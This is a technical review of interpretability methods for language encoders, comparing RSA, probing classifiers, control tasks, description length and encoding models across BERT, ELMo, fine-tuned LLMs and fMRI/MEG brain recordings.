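Chrupała and Alishahi tested RSA and a probe on the same networks, using an artificial language in which they knew the structure and meaning of every expression. Its expressions add and subtract single digits modulo 10. For example, ((6+2)-(3+7)) evaluates to 8, because the left part is 8 and the right part is 0.

A small recurrent network reads an arithmetic expression symbol by symbol and encodes it as a vector of 128 numbers. One copy was trained to predict the expression's value, another to predict the depth of its syntax tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with each operator before its arguments, as in (-(+62)(+37)). A fourth copy was left untrained, with random weights.

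The probe was a linear regression on the final vector. Its scores are correlations between predicted and true values on held-out expressions. The RSA scores use cosine distance for the vectors. The hypothesis matrices use differences in value, differences in depth, or the tree kernel with λ = ½.

| Training task | Value, probe | Value, RSA | Depth, probe | Depth, RSA | Tree kernel, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
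| None (random weights) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Depth | −0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Rewriting | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Both methods score highest for value in the network trained on value, and for depth in the one trained on depth. But in the network trained on value, the probe scores 0.70 for depth while RSA scores only 0.05. A low RSA score therefore does not prove that information is absent. This network encodes depth, but depth has little influence on which expressions are close together in its representations.

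The probe scores 0.70 on the trained network but 0.80 on the untrained one, so training on value did not add the information the probe uses and may have made it harder to extract. A likely source of that information is length, since an expression with k operators has 4k + 1 symbols and longer expressions generally have deeper trees.

With the tree kernel, RSA gives the untrained network a score of −0.33, so expressions with more similar trees tended to have less similar vectors. Training the network to rewrite expressions raised the score to 0.53. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute the negative score to the tree kernel's mostly high dissimilarities and the untrained network's mostly low ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pearson's coefficient ignores the difference between the two averages.

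The table shows that a low probe score doesn't prove that information is absent either, a point Chrupała and Alishahi do not discuss. The rewriting network reproduced expressions with almost no error, and its decoder started from the final vector, so that vector must contain everything needed to work out the value. Yet the linear probe scores 0.02, because working out the value takes arithmetic that a linear probe cannot do.

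Later work on language supports the same caution. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear classifier can decode it. It describes a non-linear version of the structural probe that recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's vectors may remain sensitive to word choice in layers where a linear probe becomes worse at identifying the words.

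### A hybrid of the two methods

Chrupała and Alishahi also proposed RSA-regress, which adds a trained regression to RSA so that it can look for one kind of information within the vectors. It has three steps:

1. Choose a set of reference expressions, 200 in this experiment, to serve as anchors.
2. Describe each remaining expression by its similarity to every anchor, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the syntax trees. Each expression then has two lists of 200 numbers.
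3. Train a regularised linear regression to predict the second list from the first, and correlate its predictions with the true values on held-out expressions.

The lists have the same length whatever form the original representations take, so the regression can handle trees. Because it can give some anchors more weight than others, it can also detect information that has little effect on the overall geometry. In the network trained on value, RSA-regress scores 0.55 for depth, much closer to the probe's 0.70 than to RSA's 0.05.

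It also shares the probe's weakness. The untrained network scores 0.63 on the tree kernel, compared with 0.96 for the network trained on rewriting. In the English experiment with λ = 1, a bag of words scores 0.40 although its RSA score is −0.01, and BERT's best layer scores 0.52 without training and only 0.60 with it.

Subtracting the untrained baseline is less informative for a regression than for RSA. A regression can predict the trees from random and trained vectors in quite different ways, but the subtraction treats the two as if they were the same. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore advise reporting plain RSA scores alongside RSA-regress scores.

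### Classifiers that could not have worked

Lepori and McCoy had a good reason to use RSA to compare two nouns' influence on a verb's vector, since a probe might recover both nouns equally well. They report in an appendix that they also tried classifiers on this question and that the classifiers failed. The design of the classifiers explains this failure better than the possibility that RSA detects something probes miss.

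Each classifier received BERT's vector for the verb joined to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence. The subject classifier predicted whether that word was the verb's subject. "The doctors by the cars are ugly" has six words apart from the verb, and only "doctors" is the subject, so always predicting "no" is right 83% of the time. The subject classifier reached 83.2% accuracy but identified only 0.3% of the subjects. The classifiers for the other noun, for relative clauses and for pronouns did no better than always predicting "no".

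They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With g for the GloVe vector and v for BERT's verb vector, the sum is

w₁·g + w₂·v + c

No term in this sum depends on whether g and v match. Within a sentence, w₂·v is the same for all six words, so BERT's vector shifts their scores equally and cannot favour one noun over the other. The GloVe vector doesn't help either, because any noun can be the subject or the other noun. If every noun fills both roles equally often, the best fit gives each noun a probability of about one half and every other word a probability near zero, whatever BERT's vector contains. The small probabilities on the other words push the nouns slightly below one half, so the classifier predicts no almost every time.

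This explanation is inferred from the design. Lepori and McCoy did not test it, but it fits their results closely. A fair test would need a classifier with a term that multiplies elements of g by elements of v. One vector has 300 elements and the other has 768, so including every product would require 230,400 weights. The training set had fewer than 9,000 examples, so the classifier would need strong regularisation.

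A simpler probe predicts the words themselves. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector. In one test, the vector was a language model's output for the final full stop, and the probes were highly accurate for all three words in every model. Probes can therefore find this information, but when they all do well, their accuracy does not show which word matters most. Lepori and McCoy's reason for using RSA therefore still holds, even though the comparison in their appendix doesn't support it.

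### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy reflects the encoder or the probe's own ability to memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. To do well on this control task, a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

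| Probe on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but over 20 points better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

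Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second context-sensitive layer than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from how easily a probe can identify words there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

The control task also has faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is unlike real language because it gives each word a single tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible probe for the task therefore only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe. An encoder's vectors contain the identity of words, so a high control score partly reflects the encoder. The paper's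 own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to new questions. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original form for parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning succeed when researchers insert them elsewhere. Success depends partly on a state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

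### Measuring how hard a property is to decode

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with description length. They imagine a sender who knows the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe that both can train. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits, which is about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5.

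In the version they call the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both parties train a probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have gone through. If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block,

description length = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂p(label)

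where the sum covers the remaining labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The total is small if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

The table compares real and random tags for ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Description lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
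|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First with context | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second with context | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took 75% more bits. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was always shorter for the real tags. In the two upper layers, the probe's random starting weights determined whether accuracy was higher on the real or the random tags, but the description lengths still differed clearly.

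Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained encoders better than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, accuracy at labelling phrases fell from 86.4% to 77.6%, while the description length nearly doubled, from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits.

Measuring description length answers much of Abdou and colleagues' objection about the ceiling, because a probe can decode two properties equally well but need more examples to learn one than the other. Lepori and McCoy acknowledge that this method makes probing better suited to questions of degree. They suspect that description length and representational geometry are related, but leave this for future work. The connection is plausible because properties that account for more of the variance are often easier to learn from few examples.

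### Metric-learning encoding models

Merchant and colleagues note that probes can learn to ignore everything except their target. A probe can give an irrelevant unit a weight near zero, whereas RSA includes that unit in every distance it computes. Probes are therefore more robust to signals unrelated to the property under study, such as those from dominant units, but they can miss large changes elsewhere in the vectors.

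Metric-learning encoding models, which Jalouzot and colleagues introduced, instead estimate how much each of several features contributes to the distances. In the simplest version, the model of the distance between sentences i and j is

distance² = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

where δ₁ is 1 if the sentences differ in the first feature, such as tense, and 0 if they don't. The weights cannot be negative, and a regularised regression chooses them to match the squared distances between the encoder's vectors. This resembles the regression that separates syntax from sentence length, but includes many features at once. To measure a feature's importance, Jalouzot and colleagues shuffle its values in a way that preserves its relation to the other features and see how much worse the predictions become.

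One study applied the method to CLS vectors from the 12-layer BERT, using sentences generated from templates. Among short sentences, whether a sentence was a question or a statement affected distance most in every layer. Tense had its greatest influence in layer 5, and grammatical person became important only from layer 7. The order of the leading features was the same in 25 other copies of BERT trained from different random weights. In an untrained BERT, each feature's importance hardly changed from layer to layer.

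Representational Similarity Analysis and probing classifiers differ most clearly on sentences with relative clauses. A linear classifier decoded perfectly in every layer whether the clause belongs to the subject, as in "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress", or to the object. Yet the importance of this feature to the representational geometry changed by about three orders of magnitude around layer 5. The classifier's task may have been unusually easy, because sentences from a few templates vary far less than ordinary text. But the result shows that a classifier can decode a feature perfectly in every layer and still miss a large change in geometry.

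The method requires researchers to list the relevant features in advance, and Jalouzot and colleagues assume that the features' effects are additive. They also suggest that features with a large effect on distance are important for the model's later computations, but they did not test this by altering the vectors and measuring the effect on BERT's output.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

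Removing information from the vectors is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an approach by Elazar and colleagues, who used a linear probe to find the directions that carry a feature, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If performance stays the same, the model probably did not rely on what the probe found.

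Recent work often combines probing with a test of whether the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound rather than spelling, as in "a university" and "an hour". It first uses a probe to find a direction for the initial sound of the next word, then tests whether the model uses that direction to predict the article.

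In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far a probe's findings can differ from what a model uses. They broke down the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model, with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Removing features that the probe shared with the model changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for equally large random sets. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model, but removing them mainly disturbed the probe's answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the direction of a probe's weights is not enough to identify the features a model uses.

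## Comparing layers, contexts and fine-tuned versions of an encoder

RSA can also compare an encoder with itself. Researchers change one thing, such as the layer, the text in front of the stimuli or the training, and correlate the two resulting dissimilarity matrices. A score of 1 means the change preserved the pattern of distances between the stimuli, and lower scores mean it altered that pattern more.

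The score does not measure how far individual vectors moved. For instance, rotating them all together leaves the cosine distances unchanged, so the score is still 1. A high score also does not show which features the two sets of vectors share. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes the same limit for CKA.

These comparisons involve no measurement noise, so an unchanged encoder scores exactly 1 when compared with itself. It is harder to say whether a score of 0.8 represents a large change. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by comparing scores across layers, tasks or models.

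### Adding context

Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) introduced representational stability analysis in *Blackbox meets blackbox*. The method applies RSA to copies of one model that differ in a single condition. They varied how much text the model received before the target words, from none, to the earlier words of the sentence, to preceding sentences as well. The extra text should change a layer's dissimilarity matrix if the layer represents the topic or whom a pronoun refers to, but not if it represents only the current word. Abnar and colleagues therefore treated sensitivity to context as an imperfect sign of deeper linguistic processing.

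Their stimuli were the words of a chapter from a Harry Potter novel, for which fMRI recordings of readers already existed. They tested ELMo, the 12-layer BERT and GoogleLM, a 2016 language model that processes text from left to right. ELMo and GoogleLM are two-layer LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one word at a time and carry a summary of the text forward. They compared the vectors within each set using cosine similarity, and the resulting matrices using Pearson's coefficient.

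In both LSTMs, the first layer was less sensitive to context than the second, whereas BERT's first layer was more sensitive than its last. Context beyond about three sentences made almost no difference to the LSTMs' vectors, but BERT's kept changing by a roughly constant amount with each addition.

Abnar and colleagues point out that each BERT layer connects every word directly to every other word, however far away, so sensitivity to distant text is not surprising. They could only speculate about why the last layer was less sensitive. Position may contribute to the sensitivity to preceding text, since BERT adds to each token a vector that encodes its place in the input. Adding sentences before a word moves it to a later position, which could change its first-layer vector even if BERT ignored their content. Replacing the preceding sentences with others of the same length would keep the position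 fixed and isolate the effect of content.

A recent study of chat models suggests that content matters a great deal. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared models with themselves under different system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's message. They ran 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 100 queries, with each of 20 prompts and with none. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA with the no-prompt version fell below 0.95. Under identical prompts, the average was 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. (They place the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures make it about 16, which is still ample.)

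In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average, and formatting instructions changed 45%. Safety instructions changed only 7%, although they were slightly longer than the persona prompts. A linear probe could still identify the prompt category at every layer, which is another case where information is present but has little effect on the geometry. The share of changed layers, averaged over all the prompts, ranged from 4% in the smallest Qwen model to 69% in OLMo-2-7B, so BERT's behaviour is a poor guide to how context affects other transformers.

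A change in geometry does not always accompany better use of context. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how straight a path a sequence's vectors follow from token to token in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. When the text was a random walk over a grid of words, more context straightened the path in the middle layers and improved the model's predictions. When the text was a list of questions and answers, adding examples did not consistently change the straightness of the path through the answers, even when the model answered correctly. Aspects of the geometry other than straightness may have changed.

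### Comparing layers and models

Abnar and colleagues also compared the first and last layers of each model. The scores were about 0.75 and 0.80 in the two LSTMs and about 0.35 in BERT, and they hardly depended on the amount of context.

BERT scores lower partly because its first and last layers are eleven steps apart, while those of the LSTMs are only one step apart. If every step introduced changes unrelated to the earlier matrices, the scores for successive steps would multiply, and eleven steps at 0.91 each would give 0.35. Real layers may not behave this way, but the calculation shows that a single BERT layer could rearrange words less than an LSTM's second layer does.

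Differences between layers develop during training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses CKA to compare the layers of a language model at successive checkpoints. Early in training, many pairs of layers were highly similar. Later, distant layers became less similar and the network divided into blocks of similar layers. A low score between the first and last layers of a trained model therefore results partly from training, not just from stacking many layers.

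The Universal Sentence Encoder was the outlier among the models in the 2019 study. It is a transformer like BERT, but it learned from sentence-level tasks. BERT's geometry was closer to that of ELMo and GoogleLM, which, like BERT, learned to predict words. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the training task explains this. Their explanation is reasonable but rests on one model, which also learned from different text and was designed to represent whole sentences.

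Models that share a design and a training task can match layer by layer. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) uses CKA to compare Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems. Similarity was highest between layers at corresponding depths throughout the networks.

### BERT before and after fine-tuning

To adapt an encoder to a task, developers usually add a small output layer and continue training the whole network on labelled examples. This is fine-tuning. In 2020, Merchant and colleagues used RSA to find out which layers it changes in the 12-layer BERT. They chose three tasks:

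- **MNLI**, a collection of over 433,000 sentence pairs, asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- **SQuAD**, with over 100,000 questions, asks the model to mark the part of a passage that answers a question.
- **Dependency parsing** asks for the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

For the main comparison, Merchant and colleagues drew 5,000 tokens at random from Wikipedia sentences, giving about 12.5 million pairs of tokens. They calculated each pair's cosine similarity in each layer of the original and fine-tuned models, and correlated the two resulting similarity matrices with Pearson's coefficient. They averaged the scores over their three pretrained copies of BERT.

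The layers closest to the input barely changed in any of the models. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Parsing caused the changes that reached closest to the input, starting at layer 4 or 5. Merchant and colleagues excluded the last layer when comparing tasks because it is especially sensitive to each task's output format.

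Part of this pattern could come from backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output layer down. The gradients can shrink along the way, so the top layers may change most whatever the task. But this cannot explain why fine-tuning on parsing changed layers much further down than fine-tuning on MNLI did.

The amount of change also depended on the text. Similarity scores were considerably lower on MNLI and SQuAD examples that the model had not seen in training than on Wikipedia sentences. The trends were similar when the researchers used only the first sentence of each MNLI pair or only the SQuAD questions, so the two-part format of the examples does not explain the difference. Subject matter probably doesn't explain the SQuAD result either, because SQuAD passages also come from Wikipedia. The SQuAD scores may be lower simply because the text includes questions. Whatever the cause,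 an RSA study that tests a fine-tuned encoder only on general text will underestimate how much fine-tuning changed it.

### Testing whether the changes mattered

RSA can show that fine-tuning changed a layer, but not whether the task required the change. Merchant and colleagues tested this with two further experiments. In the first, they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, which kept those layers' RSA scores with the original at 1, and measured how well the rest of the network could learn the task. However, a model with frozen lower layers might do well without much new processing, because BERT's upper layers already contain useful features from pretraining. In the second experiment, they therefore removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the remaining ones.

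| Task | Where RSA shows change | Effect of freezing lower layers | Layers needed after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mainly the last layers | Little loss until freezing reaches the last two layers | 3 |
| SQuAD | Above layer 7 | Clear loss if three or fewer layers can change | 5 |
| Parsing | From layer 4 or 5 | Faster loss than in the other tasks | More than in the other tasks |

The tasks are in the same order in every column, which supports the RSA results. Merchant and colleagues conclude that most MNLI examples require only shallow processing, although drawing inferences from text is hard in general.

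The freezing experiment shows that a model can perform well without changes to its lower layers. It does not show that the changes RSA detected in the ordinary fine-tuned model were responsible for its performance, because a partly frozen network may learn the task in another way. A more direct test would be to put the original vectors back into one layer of the fine-tuned model and measure how much accuracy falls.

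### What probes found in the same models

Merchant and colleagues also trained probes to test whether BERT had lost linguistic information. The table gives results for five of the eight properties they examined. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the probe's answers that were correct with the share of true answers it found. The last four columns give the difference from the original BERT.

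| Property | Original BERT | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

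Most of the losses are close to the variation between fine-tuning runs (about 0.7 points), and all are far smaller than the losses with random weights. The structural probe, which recovers distances in the dependency tree, improved in layers 5 and above of the parsing model, close to where RSA first showed change. In the MNLI and SQuAD models, the probe lost a little accuracy, mostly in the last layer.

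Fine-tuning could therefore change the top layers considerably and still leave their linguistic information available to a probe, which does not have to use whatever else fine-tuning adds.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped words by their task labels, measured the distances between the groups, and correlated these distances before and after fine-tuning. This is effectively RSA with labels as the stimuli. They confirmed that the higher layers change more, but even there the correlation stayed above 0.5 in all four tasks they could test this way. The measure doesn't capture movement within a group, so individual words may have moved more than these correlations suggest.

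Fine-tuning mostly increased the distances between groups, which made the labels easier to separate, but it could also make other distinctions harder to recover. Fine-tuning BERT to sort prepositions into 40 classes by function moved every class farther from its nearest neighbour. Fine-tuning it on parts of speech, which puts all prepositions in one class, moved all 40 closer to their neighbours, and a probe's accuracy on the functions fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning preserves linguistic information therefore has exceptions when the new task gives different things the same label.

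### Fine-tuning in newer models

The main pattern from 2020 also appears in later text-generating models. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task. They used CKA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning. In every model and task, roughly the last tenth of the layers changed most. The largest model has seven billion weights, so the result may not extend to the much larger models now in use.

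Other studies find the same stability near the input and the same variation between tasks. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), on translation between English and Indian languages, the early layers stayed almost identical to the pretrained model's and the middle ones changed moderately. Models fine-tuned for different languages often had CKA scores above 0.95 at layer 36 on the source side, but some scores on the target side fell below 0.20. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on two paraphrase-detection tasks left even the final layer close to the original, while fine-tuning to judge sentiment or grammatical acceptability changed the upper layers more.

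Li and colleagues then asked whether the layers that change most are also the most important for the task. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much a model's output would change if the signal between two of its components were corrupted. To check the estimates, they corrupted the 400 top-ranked connections, which reduced performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random ones. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers that had changed most. They based this finding mainly on changes in how much each token draws on the others, rather than on CKA.

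The changes may still be useful even if change and importance are only weakly linked. Pretraining may already have produced components that the task needs, and these can be essential without changing at all. Li and colleagues tested the effect of some changes directly by fine-tuning two of the models on one task while freezing the components that were important for both that task and another. Performance on the other task was 2 to 84% better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried. The changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to these shared components therefore affect behaviour, even though the layers that contain them need not stand out in a comparison of representations.

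## Comparing encoders with brain recordings and human judgments

Researchers can compare two versions of an encoder using only the vectors each version produces. To compare an encoder with people, they must also decide which measurement belongs to which word, which parts of the brain to include, and how to combine data from people who respond differently. Each decision can change the RSA score.

### From scans to dissimilarity matrices

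The fMRI signal peaks four to six seconds after nerve cells start firing, so a scan mostly reflects what the person read a few seconds earlier. In the recordings that Abnar and colleagues used, eight people read a chapter of Harry Potter one word at a time. Each word stayed on the screen for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so four words appeared per image. With a delay of four seconds, the image taken during "boy he hated more" is matched with "Harry had never believed", which appeared two images earlier. Abnar and colleagues tried several delays.

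Each image contained about 40,000 voxels, many of which had nothing to do with reading. Abnar and colleagues dropped voxels whose signal never changed, ranked the brain's regions by how similarly they responded in the eight readers, and kept the top 16, which left about 10,000 voxels per reader. This selection tends to keep regions that respond consistently to the story, but it can exclude a region that matters for language if people use it in different ways.

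Dissimilarity matrices are comparable across people, so researchers can average them and compare the average with a model, as in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024). Abnar and colleagues instead calculated a score for each reader and averaged the scores. Averaging the matrices first cancels some individual noise and tends to give higher scores, so results from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

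Abnar and colleagues did not report a noise ceiling (the estimated range for a perfect model's score), but they found an average score of about 0.55 between pairs of readers' brains. If every pair had this score, the noise ceiling would run from about 0.70 to 0.78. This range is above 0.55 because an average over several readers' matrices is less noisy than one reader's matrix.

However, the figure of 0.55 may be too high. If it comes from the 16 selected regions, it is inflated because those regions were chosen for their similarity across readers. Images taken close together in time also resemble each other in any brain, because the blood response lasts several seconds. Two people's matrices could therefore agree somewhat even if they were reading different books.

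### The Harry Potter recordings

All the models matched the brain recordings best at a delay of four seconds, as expected from the timing of the blood response. The two LSTMs (ELMo and GoogleLM) came closest, and the first layer of each scored higher than the second. BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder and averaged GloVe vectors scored lower. This order was the same at every delay and did not match the models' performance on language tasks.

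Giving the models more of the preceding text lowered the match between the brain recordings and BERT's last layer, GoogleLM's second layer and the Universal Sentence Encoder, although more context usually helps models with language tasks. Abnar and colleagues concluded that the recordings show signs of shallow language processing but no evidence of deeper processing, which combines information from several sentences.

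They suggested that the models may represent nearby context well and wider context badly, or that the brain's representations may not include the wider context. Readers might instead represent the wider context in a form that the analysis misses, since one fMRI image covers two seconds of reading and standard RSA gives no extra weight to the part of a pattern that reflects context.

Abnar and colleagues describe the scores as very low for every model, so the order of the models depends on differences between weak correlations and should be treated with caution. Different regions of one brain had an average score of 0.4 with each other, while the same region in two brains scored only 0.12. One would expect the opposite if people process stories in similar parts of the brain. Head movement and scanner drift could explain some of the difference, because they affect a whole brain at once.

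### Predicting BERT's vectors from brain activity

In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) asked which training tasks make BERT more like the brain. They used fMRI recordings of eight adults who read 384 simple factual sentences, such as "A man is a male human adult", and thought about their meaning. They used decoding, which goes from the brain to the model. They reduced each person's roughly 200,000 voxels to 256 principal components and trained a regularised regression to predict BERT's CLS vector from them.

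They scored the predictions on held-out sentences by squared error and by the rank of the correct sentence when they sorted all 384 sentences by cosine distance from the predicted vector.

Gauthier and Levy fine-tuned BERT on paraphrase detection, question answering, inference and sentiment. None of these tasks significantly improved decoding from brain recordings, and all except paraphrase detection made it significantly worse. They then designed training tasks that removed particular kinds of information. In one, they shuffled the words within each paragraph and trained BERT to fill in hidden words, which removes most clues to syntax. This improved both measures of decoding, squared error and rank, and the resulting vectors also did better than averaged GloVe vectors. Training BERT to predict only a hidden word's part of speech lowered the squared error but did not significantly change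 the rank.

The rank is better evidence than the squared error. Any training that makes BERT's sentence vectors less spread out will reduce the squared error, even if the brain data predict them no better. The rank depends only on angles, so the overall scale of the vectors does not affect it.

A structural probe confirmed that BERT lost syntactic information as it trained on shuffled words, though it kept more than GloVe has. Gauthier and Levy suggest that the brain may still represent syntax, but that fMRI may be too slow to capture it, a linear regression may be unable to recover it, or people asked only to think about a sentence's meaning may have read superficially. The limits of fMRI are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an earlier study they cite found that word predictions based on grammar explained fMRI activity that simple word-sequence statistics did not.

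### Encoding models

An encoding model works in the other direction, from the encoder's vectors to the brain. Despite its name, it is a regression and not an encoder. Let X be the table of vectors, with one row per stimulus, and Y the table of brain responses to the same stimuli. The regression finds the table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, by testing several values, as in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025).

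*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) applies this method to fMRI recordings from nine runs. It fits the regression on eight runs and predicts the ninth, repeating this until each run has been predicted once. The score is the average correlation between predicted and measured responses. The regression uses the vectors at five delays, so it can estimate the timing of the blood response from the data.

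Like a probe, an encoding model can give little or no weight to units that do not help its predictions, so it can detect a relationship that RSA misses. A high encoding score therefore shows that the region's response can be predicted from the encoder's vectors, but not that the same sentences are similar to each other in both the region and the encoder.

However, the regression needs enough data to learn its weights. Abnar and colleagues also fitted a small encoding model to their recordings, using GoogleLM's first layer. They warn that with so many dimensions and so few scans, a poor prediction could mean either that the regression failed to learn the relationship between the layer and the recordings or that there was none.

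### Whether the two methods rank models alike

Abnar and colleagues point out a possible conflict between the methods. In 2018, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth used encoding models and found that the higher layers of an LSTM better predicted activity in regions involved in higher-level language processing. With RSA, the lowest layers of ELMo and GoogleLM were the most similar to brain activity. The two studies analysed different recordings, though, so the method may not explain the difference.

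The direction of the regression may matter too. *Neural Language Taskonomy* (2022) used encoding to compare models trained on different language tasks. A reviewer thought its findings were very different from Gauthier and Levy's, and the published reply points out that Gauthier and Levy measured decoding.

Simulations can isolate the effect of the method because the right answer is known. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated a response to each of 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features. They then replaced five of the features to create a rival model, and checked whether regression and RSA each selected the original. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three ways of generating the response. In one, the response was a weighted sum of the features. In the other two, it depended on a stimulus's position along the main axis of the model's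 representational geometry, either linearly or through an S-shaped curve. The table shows how often each method selected the original model when RSA used correlation distance.

| How the response arose | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position in the geometry, straight line | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position in the geometry, S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

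Regression significantly outperformed the Spearman version of RSA in the first row, and both versions of RSA significantly outperformed regression in the last. The other differences from regression were not significant. RSA's advantage also depended on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance and Pearson's coefficient, its accuracy in the last row was only 83.4%.

Correlated features could lower RSA's accuracy even when they had no effect on the response. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten such features from 0.2 to 0.8, RSA's accuracy with Pearson's coefficient fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression's accuracy stayed near 94%. This is a concern for encoders whose variance lies mostly in a few directions.

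Gao and colleagues also used simulated fMRI data to test a hybrid method that fits a regression to the voxels and then applies RSA to the regression's predictions. The fitting raised the scores of both the original model and its rival but didn't consistently make them easier to tell apart. A better fit to the brain is therefore not enough to show that a model is the better one.

A test on real data used the time people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. With all 4,026 words, word frequency explained these times better than emotional associations did, whichever method was used. In small samples, however, how consistently RSA ranked frequency above emotional associations depended on the distance measure.

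### Equal predictions from different geometries

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) found that several models can predict brain activity about equally well and still differ in geometry. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of nerve cell activity and tracks changes much faster than fMRI. They recorded a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, then 22 people listening to the recordings for about an hour in total.

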